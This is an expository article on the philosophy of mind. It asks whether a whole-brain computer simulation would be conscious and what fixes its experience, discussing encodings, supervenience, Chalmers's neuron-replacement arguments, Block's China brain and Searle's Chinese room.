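# Whether a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious, and whether its physical states fix a definite experience

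## What a brain simulation is and what is being asked about it

A brain simulation is a running computer program whose stored data represent the parts of a brain and whose steps represent how those parts change. The parts may be neurons, molecules or single particles. Neuroscientists already run partial simulations. Philosophers of mind are mostly interested in a simulation that nobody can build yet, one that correctly models how every relevant part of a whole human brain changes, so that the simulated brain goes through the same sequence of states as a living one would. If programmers gave this brain a simulated body and a simulated cup of coffee, it would move its simulated lips and tongue as people do when they describe the taste of coffee.

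One question about this machine is whether running the program produces any experience at all. Another is whether anything settles which experience it produces, such as the taste of coffee rather than a toothache. The computer holds patterns of electric charge, which represent a brain tasting coffee only under some rule for reading them. Under a different rule they represent something else, or nothing in particular. So someone can be sure that the machine feels something and still need to explain what makes it feel one thing rather than another. Doubt about the second question can also lead to doubt about the first. If the only experience the machine could produce is the simulated person's, and no fact settles what that person is experiencing, it is hard to maintain that there is any experience at all.

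### The computer, the bits and the simulated particles

The phrase "the physical state of the simulation" can refer to three things. The hardware state is the physical state of the computer, including its own particles, the charges in its memory cells, and the voltages on its wires. The stored bits are the pattern of ones and zeros that engineers read off from those charges. The simulated particle state is the positions and motions of the brain's particles, as the numbers in memory represent them.

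The computer and the simulated brain have little in common physically. Two simulated atoms may be a tenth of a nanometre apart while their records are stored on different chips, and a simulated microsecond may take an hour to compute. An operator can move the whole record to another part of memory, which greatly changes the hardware state but leaves the simulated particle state unchanged.

Each layer is connected to the next by an encoding, a rule for which stored pattern stands for which number or state. Suppose a program stores a particle's position along one axis in a single byte, or eight bits, and the byte is 11000000. As an unsigned number, its eight places are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the byte is 128 + 64 = 192. In two's complement, the usual convention for numbers that may be negative, the leading place is worth −128 and the others keep their values, so the same byte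 is −128 + 64 = −64. The particle is therefore 192 units to the right of the origin under the first encoding and 64 units to the left under the second, although the eight memory cells are in the same state. Which voltage stands for 1 is also a convention. If the lower voltage stands for 1 instead of the higher, the same cells read 00111111, which is 63.

Running the program may not settle which reading of the byte is right. Suppose the particle moves five units to the right, so the processor adds 00000101 to the byte and gets 11000101. That is 197 on the unsigned reading and −59 in two's complement. Both answers are correct, and processors normally use the same circuit to add both kinds of number. But if the program checks whether the particle is to the left of the origin, the processor has to treat the byte as either signed or unsigned, and it does physically different things in the two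 cases. So the operations a program performs can narrow down the readings that fit it. A large part of the dispute is about how far they do so for a whole simulated brain.

Engineers who plan such machines usually call them emulations. The roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) calls a model a simulation if it mimics a system's outward results and an emulation if it also mimics the causal workings inside. Philosophers use both names, but the machine they discuss is an emulation in this sense. A footnote in the roadmap defines emulation formally. Let the brain's state x change by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and let the computer's state X change by X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)). The computer emulates the brain if their outputs match and F and f are the same rule "up to a bijective transformation" of X, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling of the computer's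 states turns F into f.

This definition requires at least one suitable relabelling but allows more than one. The unsigned and two's complement readings are both one-to-one relabellings of the 256 possible bytes, and under either one the adding circuit's operation represents moving the particle five units to the right, as long as the particle stays clear of the point where the available numbers run out. Having more than one reading is harmless in engineering, because the engineer chooses an encoding and sticks to it, but it matters a great deal if the machine's experience is supposed to depend on what its states represent.

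### Levels of detail and the present state of the work

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a program might represent a brain. The coarsest has software modules that perform the functions of mental faculties, but no simulated neurons. The fourth level has individual neurons that fire and synapses whose strength changes. The fifth adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and the sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The tenth tracks the positions of individual molecules, and the eleventh includes quantum interactions within and between them. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, the consensus appeared to be that levels four to six would be detailed enough, though two participants suspected that the states and distribution of protein complexes might matter, at least at first.

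A brain simulation can leave out the lowest level of physical detail only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the behaviour of the larger parts is insensitive to the details of the smaller ones. Digital computers have this property. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the bits in the old machine's memory and how its processor changes them, but it can leave out the electronics because small variations in current don't affect the logic. Nobody knows whether the brain has scale separation or, if it does, at which scale.

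Philosophers often imagine simulating every particle in a brain, so that no one can object that the program has left out something important. A rough count suggests that this is far beyond current practice. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Einstein's brain weighed 2.71 pounds, 10% less than average, so an average brain weighs about 3 pounds, or 1.4 kilograms. Treated as water, that is about 4.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, or about 10²⁶ atoms. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives about 10¹¹ neurons and 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so there are roughly 10¹⁵ atoms per neuron. Listing every atom's position and velocity, with six numbers per atom and four bytes per number, would take about 3 × 10²⁷ bytes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the images needed to map every synapse in a human brain would take 2 to 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes,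 roughly a millionth as much. A full quantum description would take far more than the list of positions and velocities.

No existing brain simulation comes close to the machine in the philosophers' example, and experiments on these simulations cannot yet decide much about it. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that, as of September 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the resolution of single synapses existed only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In humans, it was about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. No one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution. Worm models with a simulated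 body reproduced basic behaviours, and models spanning the fly's brain correctly predicted neural responses in circuits for feeding and grooming. Simulations of roughly human scale had run on supercomputers, but they were hardware tests that used simplified neurons and did not reproduce the wiring of any actual person.

Building a working brain simulation would also leave open whether it has experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish "mind emulation", in which the program has experiences of the same kind as the original brain, from an emulation that only has the right activity and behaviour. They examine only the criteria for activity and behaviour.

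### Consciousness, functionalism and supervenience

In this debate, consciousness means having experience. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers 2026) uses the standard formula that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Intelligence, speech and self-knowledge are separate from consciousness. A newborn can feel pain without being able to report it or think about it, and a machine might report pain without feeling any.

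Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its interactions with other mental states and its effects on behaviour. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes reactions such as distress and avoidance. This definition does not include neurons, so a system made of another material could be in pain if its states were related in the right way. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability.

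Computational functionalism is the more specific view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. A functionalist can reject it, for instance by holding that the relevant causal role includes chemical effects on a living body, which a program represents but does not produce. Much of the literature on machine consciousness assumes computational functionalism. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes how Butlin, Long and colleagues drew fourteen "indicators" of consciousness from neuroscientific theories in 2023 and concluded that conscious AI systems could realistically be built in the near term "if computational functionalism is true". Their list of indicators is not evidence that computational functionalism is true. The view also needs an account of what it takes for a physical thing to run a given computation, which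 is disputed.

Supervenience is the relation on which the question of a definite experience turns. A supervenes on B if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Applied to minds, it amounts to the claim that there is a function from physical states to mental states. Let P be the set of possible physical states of a system and M the set of possible mental states, with "no experience" among them. Then mental states supervene on physical states if there is a function

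f : P → M

such that any system in physical state p is in mental state f(p).

A function gives exactly one value for each argument, but it may give the same value for many arguments. So f(p₁) and f(p₂) may both be a toothache, even though p₁ and p₂ differ in the position of a million atoms, or p₁ is a state of a brain and p₂ a state of a computer. Supervenience does rule out two systems both being in p₁ while one has a toothache and the other tastes coffee. It would therefore be an objection to supervenience if the same machine state could go with either of two experiences, but not if many different machines could have the same experience.

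Supervenience may be local or global. If it is local, p describes only the system itself, and exact physical duplicates have the same experiences wherever they are. If it is global, p describes the whole world, and duplicates in different surroundings may have different experiences. Being a banknote supervenes only globally, since a forger's perfect physical copy has the wrong history to be a banknote. Most people expect a toothache to be local, because it would be odd if rewriting a manual in another town could stop someone's pain without physically affecting them.

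The state a computer simulates seems to depend on both its hardware state h and the encoding e. This can be written as s = D(h, e), where s is the simulated state and D stands for decoding. For the byte in the earlier example, h stays the same, but D gives 192 under one encoding and −64 under the other. If the machine's experience depends on s, and e can vary while h stays the same, then the experience does not supervene on the hardware state.

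There are several possible responses. The hardware, with all its causal connections, may already fix the encoding. The encoding may instead depend on the programmers and users, which would preserve global supervenience but not local supervenience. The experience may depend on something in h unrelated to representation. Or there may be no fact about which experience the machine has. Each response has drawbacks, and defenders of simulated minds disagree about which to accept.

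The distinction between the layers also affects a common argument for simulated minds: the mind supervenes on the brain's particles, a perfect simulation gets all the particles right, and so it gets the mind right. By the first premise, anything with those particles in that arrangement has that mind, but the computer has different particles that represent them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that representing the arrangement, or reproducing its causal pattern in another material, is enough. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom list multiple realizability among the assumptions of mind emulation. They call physicalism, the view that everything supervenes on the physical, convenient but not necessary. Some forms of dualism would also let a simulation be conscious, for example if laws of nature attached experiences to certain patterns of activity.

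### The main positions and how common they are

Computational functionalists hold that a sufficiently good brain simulation would be conscious and that the computation determines what it experiences. Defenders of biological theories hold that experience depends on properties of living tissue that the program only describes. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical cause and effect inside a system, so its adherents look at the computer's circuits rather than the simulated brain. Other critics argue that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only because someone uses or interprets it in a certain way. They conclude that computation cannot be what makes anything conscious. Illusionists deny that anyone has experience in the sense that puzzles philosophers, so they ask whether a simulation would be under the same illusion as a person.

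In autumn 2020, about one thousand academic philosophers who publish in English answered a survey question on theories of consciousness. Of these, 33.0% accepted or leaned toward functionalism, 22.0% dualism and 13.3% the identity theory, on which mental states are brain states. A similar number answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, and 27.5% said the person would survive while 54.2% said the person would die. These answers are only indirect evidence of views about consciousness, since a philosopher may think that the emulation would be conscious but would be someone else. Among philosophers from the same population who answered a question about which groups have conscious members, 39.2% included future AI systems and 26.8% excluded them.

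Neuroscientists gave similar answers on functionalism in 2025. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,657 usable responses and found that 34.69% agreed that a human being is "a set of functions that could be implemented in different physical substrates". Fewer, 21.85%, agreed that neuroscience will achieve mental uploading, the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. Only 1.39% of the researchers invited responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Respondents rated five rival positions separately, and the shares in agreement add up to about 219%, which means each person agreed with about two positions on average. The 34.69% is therefore better read as the share who find functionalism plausible than as the share who hold it.

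The functionalist label is less popular among people who attend conferences on consciousness. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked attendees of two meetings in 2025 which theories they found most promising, and allowed several answers. Of the 247 who replied, 19% chose functionalist theories, 19% computational theories and 33% biological ones. The most common choice, at 39%, was global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Many of its supporters understand this broadcasting in functional terms, so the 19% probably understates support for functionalism in a broad sense. In the same poll, 39% said that some future AI systems will be conscious, almost the same share as among philosophers in 2020. None of these figures concerns what would fix the experience of a conscious machine.

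## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

Since at least 1980, philosophers have discussed what would happen to a person if surgeons replaced the neurons in their brain, one at a time, with electronic parts that do the same job. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers used this case to argue that a conscious system need not be made of living cells. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Mogensen rejects the argument but calls it perhaps the strongest one for the view that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

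### Fading qualia

The surgeons first replace one neuron with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip pick up the electrical and chemical signals that used to reach the neuron, the chip calculates how the neuron would have responded, and effectors pass the right signals on to its neighbours. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, they wire the two chips together and remove the sensors and effectors between them. They continue until only chips are left. Chalmers calls the final system Robot, which has a body and behaves exactly as the original person would.

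The argument then supposes that Robot has no experience and tries to show that this leads to something implausible:

1. The person at the start of the series is conscious, and Robot, at the end, is not.
2. Each system in the series differs from the one before by a single neuron, and all of them function in the same way.
3. So experience either vanishes all at once at some step or fades over many steps.
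4. It is implausible that replacing one neuron would end a vivid experience.
5. It is implausible that experience would fade while the person went on functioning normally.
6. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers defends the fourth premise by pointing out that if replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, an experimenter could turn that field on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. No known fundamental law contains a jump like this, and placing the jump at any particular point in the replacement, such as halfway, would be arbitrary.

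Some physical systems do respond abruptly to small changes. Sebastián and Martínez suggested in 2024, as Mogensen reports, that the vividness of experience might do so too. In their example, vividness H changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L depends on the number of active neurons. The steady levels, where this rate is zero, include H = 0 and a vivid level given by H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. As L falls from 0 to −1/4, the vivid level drops from 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only steady level left is zero, so losing one more neuron could end the experience. Mogensen replies that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. H would also pass through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, so there would still be some fading.

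The fifth premise concerns someone partway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game and talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but by hypothesis he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. Where the original person had a throbbing headache, Joe has a slight twinge, though he describes it in the same words. Unlike people falling asleep, whose abilities and judgments fade along with their experience, Joe is alert and reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to believe that conscious, rational beings are not so badly mistaken about their own experience.

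John Searle imagined that the patient might notice the change, wanting to shout that he is going blind but hearing his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this new thought. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts about the game, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips are thinking the new one.

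### Dancing qualia and organisational invariance

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the person saw red. Someone halfway between the two might see an intermediate colour, but they would be right that the experience was vivid and right about which things differed in colour. So Chalmers uses a second argument to show that a duplicate has the same experiences as the original.

Suppose the person sees red and the silicon duplicate sees blue. Between them is a series of systems in which surgeons have replaced 10%, 20% and so on, up to 90% of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences. Those two differ physically only in one tenth of the brain, which is neural in one and silicon in the other. The surgeons now put a copy of the silicon circuit into the head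 of the system with the neural circuit, as a backup, and add a switch that connects one circuit or the other to the rest of the brain.

If the original assumption is right, flipping the switch makes a red apple look blue, and flipping it back makes it look red again, so the colours "dance" before the person's eyes. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person doesn't react to the change or mention it. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could stare at an apple while its apparent colour changed from red to blue and not notice.

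From these two arguments he draws the principle of organisational invariance: any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. A functional organisation consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how the states depend on one another. If sᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t and I(t) is the input, each component follows a rule of the form

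sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), I(t))

and further rules give the outputs. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to settle everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers expects that a description neuron by neuron is detailed enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature and accepts that a duplicate without experience is logically possible, so the principle is compatible with some kinds of dualism. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, he adds that the two arguments only put neurons and chips on a par and don't explain why either should produce experience.

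Chalmers also admits some gaps in the dancing argument. If nine intermediate shades separate two reds, and no one can tell neighbouring shades apart, then a duplicate might see the slightly darker red without any noticeable jump in the series. The argument also can't rule out that experience depends on a system's distant past, because a switch cannot change where someone was born. He considers both possibilities implausible.

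### Whether a duplicate is possible

A chip has to match a neuron in every respect that could affect behaviour. For example, alcohol makes people slur their words, so if half of a drinker's brain is silicon, the chips have to detect the alcohol and change their output to produce the same slur. Neurons also form new connections and release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects nearby cells. The more of this chemistry affects behaviour, the more the chip has to resemble a living cell. Mogensen cites Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith in connection with the hypothesis that the laws of nature allow a duplicate to be made only from neurons and similar cells.

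Chalmers replies that if silicon can't duplicate a neuron's function, his principle still stands, because it only concerns systems with the same organisation. But then it wouldn't apply to a computer either. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers calls the possibility of functional duplicates "a substantive claim", and says that an algorithm could not duplicate a brain if neurons responded to their inputs in a way that no computer could calculate. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, he answered in *The Singularity* that simulating the chemistry behind this would take more detail but nothing different in kind. He also thinks an upload only needs to match the original's functioning to within roughly the range of ordinary background noise. The principle strictly covers only exact duplicates, but the case of Joe would be just as strange if his chips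 were slightly inexact, since he would still describe a vivid game.

A complete simulation avoids some of the engineering problems, because simulated nitric oxide only has to reach simulated neurons. But the replacement argument depends on hybrids in which chips and living cells work side by side, and these may be harder to build. Chalmers answers that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if experience stayed the same only between those pairs.

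Other critics think that a duplicate could leave out something that matters to experience even if it reproduced all the behaviour. Özkural (2014) points out in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* that a device that copied only the brain's electrical signals would miss part of the experience if chemical events belong to it. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes underneath the brain's computations. Anyone who holds such a view needs to explain what happens to Joe.

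### Whether people could be so wrong about their experience

People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers doesn't count this as a precedent for Joe, because these patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's mental processes work as well as the original person's. Mogensen reports that Block replied in 2023 that Joe is impaired too, because his introspection is misfiring completely. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions exactly like a healthy person, but this assumes that healthy introspection depends only on functional organisation, which a biological theorist would deny. Mogensen considers the objection reasonable, although he suspects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument, since Joe's situation is plainly bizarre.

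The evidence that rational people judge their experience correctly is similarly limited, because all of it comes from people with entirely biological brains. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue will expect the rule to fail when surgeons replace the tissue but preserve the process that produces judgments. So Chalmers's rule makes Joe's case surprising, but it is less convincing to the people Chalmers most needs to persuade.

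Carrying out the replacement would not settle whether experience stays or fades, because the chips are designed to keep the subject's reports the same. The probability of hearing "nothing has changed" is 1 in either case, so the report favours neither hypothesis. It would probably still change minds. Chalmers predicts that the subject would report no change, and says this would be hard to dispute seriously. In *Mind Uploading*, he expects that few people would seriously doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives with partly artificial brains.

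Critics of the dancing argument have tried to explain why someone might miss such a large change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in introspection failing to notice a real difference in experience if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. To notice that an apple has turned from red to blue, someone has to remember it as red. They think people remember a colour by reactivating some of the visual machinery they use to see it. If so, the silicon circuit makes the apple look blue and also makes the person remember it as blue, so they find no difference when they compare the two.

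This explanation works only if the switched circuit handles remembered colours as well as seen ones. If it does, the dancing argument is much weaker, because the person's failure to notice can be explained without any fault in attention or reasoning. Chalmers first thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading argument, even for showing that duplicates are conscious at all. Mogensen notes that Chalmers had come to prefer the fading argument by 2010. But the fading argument can't show that a duplicate sees red rather than blue, so doubts about the dancing argument make it less certain that functional organisation determines which experience a system has.

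Mogensen's own objection is that experience may neither fade nor vanish at a definite step. Suppose that the vivid experience of the basketball game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Early in the series the person definitely has the vivid experience, and at the end Robot definitely has none. In between, there is no fact about whether the vivid experience is present, but there is definitely no dimmer one. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is unclear whether a bronze statue is still there, but it is never a bronze statue of anyone else. On this view, Joe never sees pink, so he never mistakes it for red.

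The objection depends on the claim that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Otherwise, surgeons could replace only Joe's visual neurons, and he would hear the crowd but be blind without noticing. Mogensen also has to accept that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. He replies that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that consciousness isn't brain activity.

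### From artificial neurons to a program

At the end of Chalmers's series, Robot has about 10¹¹ chips, one for each neuron, all working at the same time and connected as the neurons were. An ordinary computer simulating a brain instead keeps a record for each neuron in memory, and a few processors update the records in turn. To update one neuron, a processor fetches its record and the recent activity of the neurons that connect to it, calculates its new state, and writes the result back to memory. The memory cells for one neuron never send a signal directly to the cells for another.

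The simulation still has some of the right structure. Changing the record for neuron 5 would change the record for neuron 9 in the next round of updates, just as changing neuron 5 in the brain would change neuron 9. But this influence passes through a processor that also carries the influence of every other neuron. Applying organisational invariance to the computer requires the extra premise that two systems have the same functional organisation if the states of their parts depend on one another in the same way, even if one system uses a single processor to carry all the influences in turn. Chalmers's definition refers to causal dependency between components and doesn't explicitly exclude influences that pass through a shared part, so it is compatible with this premise. Replacing neurons with chips doesn't establish the premise, though, because every system in that series has a separate part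 for each neuron.

Chalmers briefly describes a longer series, in which tiny people replace the neurons and then "double up" on their tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. Chips can double up in the same way. In each round, one chip takes over the work of two, storing both records and running twice as fast, so after 37 rounds a single processor does the work of all 10¹¹ chips. If experience faded along the way, people partway through the series would again describe a vivid basketball game that they barely experienced.

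The extended argument is weaker in one respect, because merging chips changes the system's causal layout. Replacing neurons with chips changes the material but keeps the layout, so Chalmers can say that any line between neurons and silicon would be arbitrary. Someone who thinks experience depends on the layout, as integrated information theorists do, has a reason to expect it to fade as the chips are merged. The forum post *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* similarly suggests that consciousness may require a certain physical pattern of energy flow that a general-purpose computer lacks. A commenter asked what that pattern might be and why a computer model would not account for it.

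Speed is also a problem. If each neuron needs an update every millisecond, a single processor has 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for each update. Light travels only three thousandths of a millimetre in that time, so the processor could not fetch the records from memory fast enough. At some point in the merging, the whole system therefore has to slow down, along with the simulated body and its surroundings. Chalmers acknowledges that his switch can't directly connect circuits that run at very different speeds. He thinks this leaves open only the possibility that speed alone changes experience, which he considers arbitrary.

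In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers argues from organisational invariance that a good enough simulation would be conscious. He says that a simulated computer is a computer, unlike a simulated rainstorm, which isn't wet, because being a computer depends only on organisation. His inference also needs the extra premise, because the program has to reproduce the brain's organisation as well as describe it.

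### The China brain

Ned Block gave the best-known counterexample to functionalism in 1978. He imagined the people of China acting together as a brain. Each person plays the part of a neuron, receiving radio signals from some people and sending signals to others according to a set of instructions. Radio also connects the population to an artificial body. With about 1.4 billion people and 10¹¹ neurons, each person would have to stand in for about 70 neurons, but the example works equally well with a larger population. Block thinks it would be bizarre if this arrangement produced a single mind that felt pain when someone hit the body. If it produced no such mind, the right functional organisation would not be enough for experience.

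Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience, yet they do. This comparison is a good reason to distrust the intuition against the China brain, but it doesn't show that the China brain is conscious, because each of us knows from our own case that a brain can produce experience and nobody has comparable evidence about a population. For a positive argument, he returns to the replacement series. The surgeons now replace each neuron with a person who has a radio, rather than with a chip, and the same questions arise about the cases in the middle of the series. If each neuron has its own person, he doesn't need the extra premise about shared processors.

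The philosopher Daniel Dennett also accepted that the China brain would have a mind. Functionalists who agree with him can say that none of the people in it would feel its pain, just as no single neuron feels a headache.

### A simulation worked by hand

*Consciousness of simulations and uploads* describes a more extreme case, in which a computer simulates the brain of a woman called Simone, who says that she is conscious. The computer only manipulates zeros and ones, so a person with enough pencils, paper and time could do the same calculations. The post's author can't believe that marks on paper would produce an experience, and concludes that the computer wouldn't either.

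Suppose the simulation advances one millisecond at a time and the person takes a minute to update each synapse. With 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual estimate, simulating one millisecond would take about 340 million years. Eight billion people working day and night would need about 16 days for each millisecond and about 43 years for one second of Simone's life.

One commenter replied that the hand calculation is the same as the computer simulation, "Just slower." Simone would not notice the delay, because everything in her simulated world would slow down with her. Another commenter thought people picture a clerk with a few scraps of paper, but a sped-up view would show torrents of paper constantly splitting and joining. The author later conceded that the post was essentially an argument from incredulity.

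A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that the causal links on paper are weaker. A number on a page affects the next step only if the clerk decides to carry on, whereas a voltage in a circuit drives the next step reliably. Chalmers accepts that a system of marks on paper could have experiences, but only if it preserves the causal organisation of the original. So whether the hand simulation has experiences may depend on how reliably the clerk would have followed the rules if the numbers had been different. Following the rules in such cases is one of the formal conditions for running a computation. If the clerk is reliable enough, someone who accepts that one processor working through a list can produce experience has little reason to deny that the hand simulation can too, unless speed makes a difference.

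## The objection that a simulated brain is like a simulated storm

A common objection to conscious simulations is that a simulated brain wouldn't feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The best-known version is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He wrote that no one expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched, so it is odd to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He thought the same about pain and love, and said that people who expect a simulation to produce the real thing are confusing simulation with duplication.

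The comparison supports the following argument:

1. Simulating a process is not in general enough to produce what the process produces.
2. A brain simulation simulates the process that produces experience.
3. So the mere fact that a machine simulates a brain doesn't show that it produces experience.

This conclusion is weaker than the one Searle wanted, because some simulations might still produce what they simulate. To conclude that the machine feels nothing, one also has to show that experience is like wetness in that simulating it does not produce it. Searle made the comparison only near the end of his article, after arguing that no program is enough for a mind.

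### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules, which identify the symbols only by their shapes, to choose which ones to hand out when others come in. He doesn't know that the people outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and his replies as answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

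Searle's first target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, but he applied the argument to brain simulations too. He imagines a program that simulates the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, then replaces the computer with a man who operates a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and the right answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and concludes that the simulation reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

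According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that the reply would also make the stomach a mind, since it can be described as processing information and running programs.

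Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993) defends the systems reply. He compares the man to a demon who only makes sure that each state leads to the right next one. If the demon memorises the rules, Chalmers argues, there are two minds in one place, and the demon doesn't share the other mind's experiences, just as it wouldn't share those of an ant that crawled into its skull. He answers the stomach objection by arguing that only certain computations are enough for a mind, and that very few physical systems run any given complex computation.

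Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand Chinese unless the person does, which is the point in dispute. The case is also hard to judge by imagining it, because memorising one number for each of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at one per second, would take nearly six million years. But the systems reply only shows that the man's ignorance is compatible with understanding somewhere in the system. To show that the system has a mind, Chalmers relies on an argument in which neurons are gradually replaced by demons instead of chips.

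### Which properties survive simulation

Some simulations produce the thing they simulate. In a discussion of the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a commenter points out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies, and that someone can play a real game on a simulated Atari console. Suppose a program simulates the voltage on every wire of a pocket calculator. If the user enters 7 + 5 on the simulated keys, the simulated display shows 12, and the user can rely on this answer to split a bill. But the program doesn't reproduce the calculator's mass, so the simulated calculator can't hold down a stack of papers.

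Chalmers gives a general test for telling such properties apart. A system's causal topology is its functional organisation, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. A property is an organisational invariant if it stays the same whenever the causal topology does. One can test a property by imagining moving the system, stretching it, replacing small parts with others that do the same job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one, and asking whether the property would stay the same.

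Flying fails this test because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Digestion fails because a gut with metal parts could keep the same causal topology without breaking down any food. Being a hurricane fails because a hurricane must involve wind and air. A well-designed simulation shares the causal topology of its target, so it reproduces the target's organisational invariants but only represents its other properties.

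Chalmers then argues that mental properties pass the test. He thinks learning, perception and belief are defined by their causal roles, so a system with the same causal topology as a brain has them too, apart from any contribution from the environment. If understanding is also a matter of causal role, this answers much of what Searle said about understanding Chinese. It doesn't answer the objection about pain, because Chalmers agrees that causal roles probably don't define experience. For experience he relies on the dancing qualia argument, so his reply to the storm comparison depends on whether that argument works.

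Comparing a simulated brain to a simulated storm or a simulated calculator doesn't settle whether it would be conscious. A simulated calculator still computes, but critics deny that consciousness is a computation. In *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), Harnad compares cognition to a furnace instead. A computer can simulate a furnace's causal structure but cannot implement it, because heating is a dynamical property rather than a computational one. A thermometer can confirm that a simulated furnace doesn't heat the room, but no instrument can check whether a simulated brain has experiences.

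Some defenders of simulated minds say that people should look for the wetness inside the simulation. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that simulated water may do to a simulated body what real water does to a real one, such as making it float or register cooling. This explains why the computer's user stays dry, but it leaves open the original question of whether the simulated person feels the cold.

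### The causal powers of brains

Searle groups the mind with wetness because he thinks brains have causal powers that programs lack. He expects mental states to depend on biochemistry as lactation and photosynthesis do, and nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He allows that beings without neurons, such as Martians made of different stuff, might have minds. He considers this an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

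The evidence for these powers is that brains produce minds, while it seems absurd that some machines able to run the same programs would have minds. Searle mentions a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But we can't tell which features of brains matter just from the fact that brains produce minds. The intuition that the stones couldn't have a mind is unreliable for the same reason as the intuition about the China brain.

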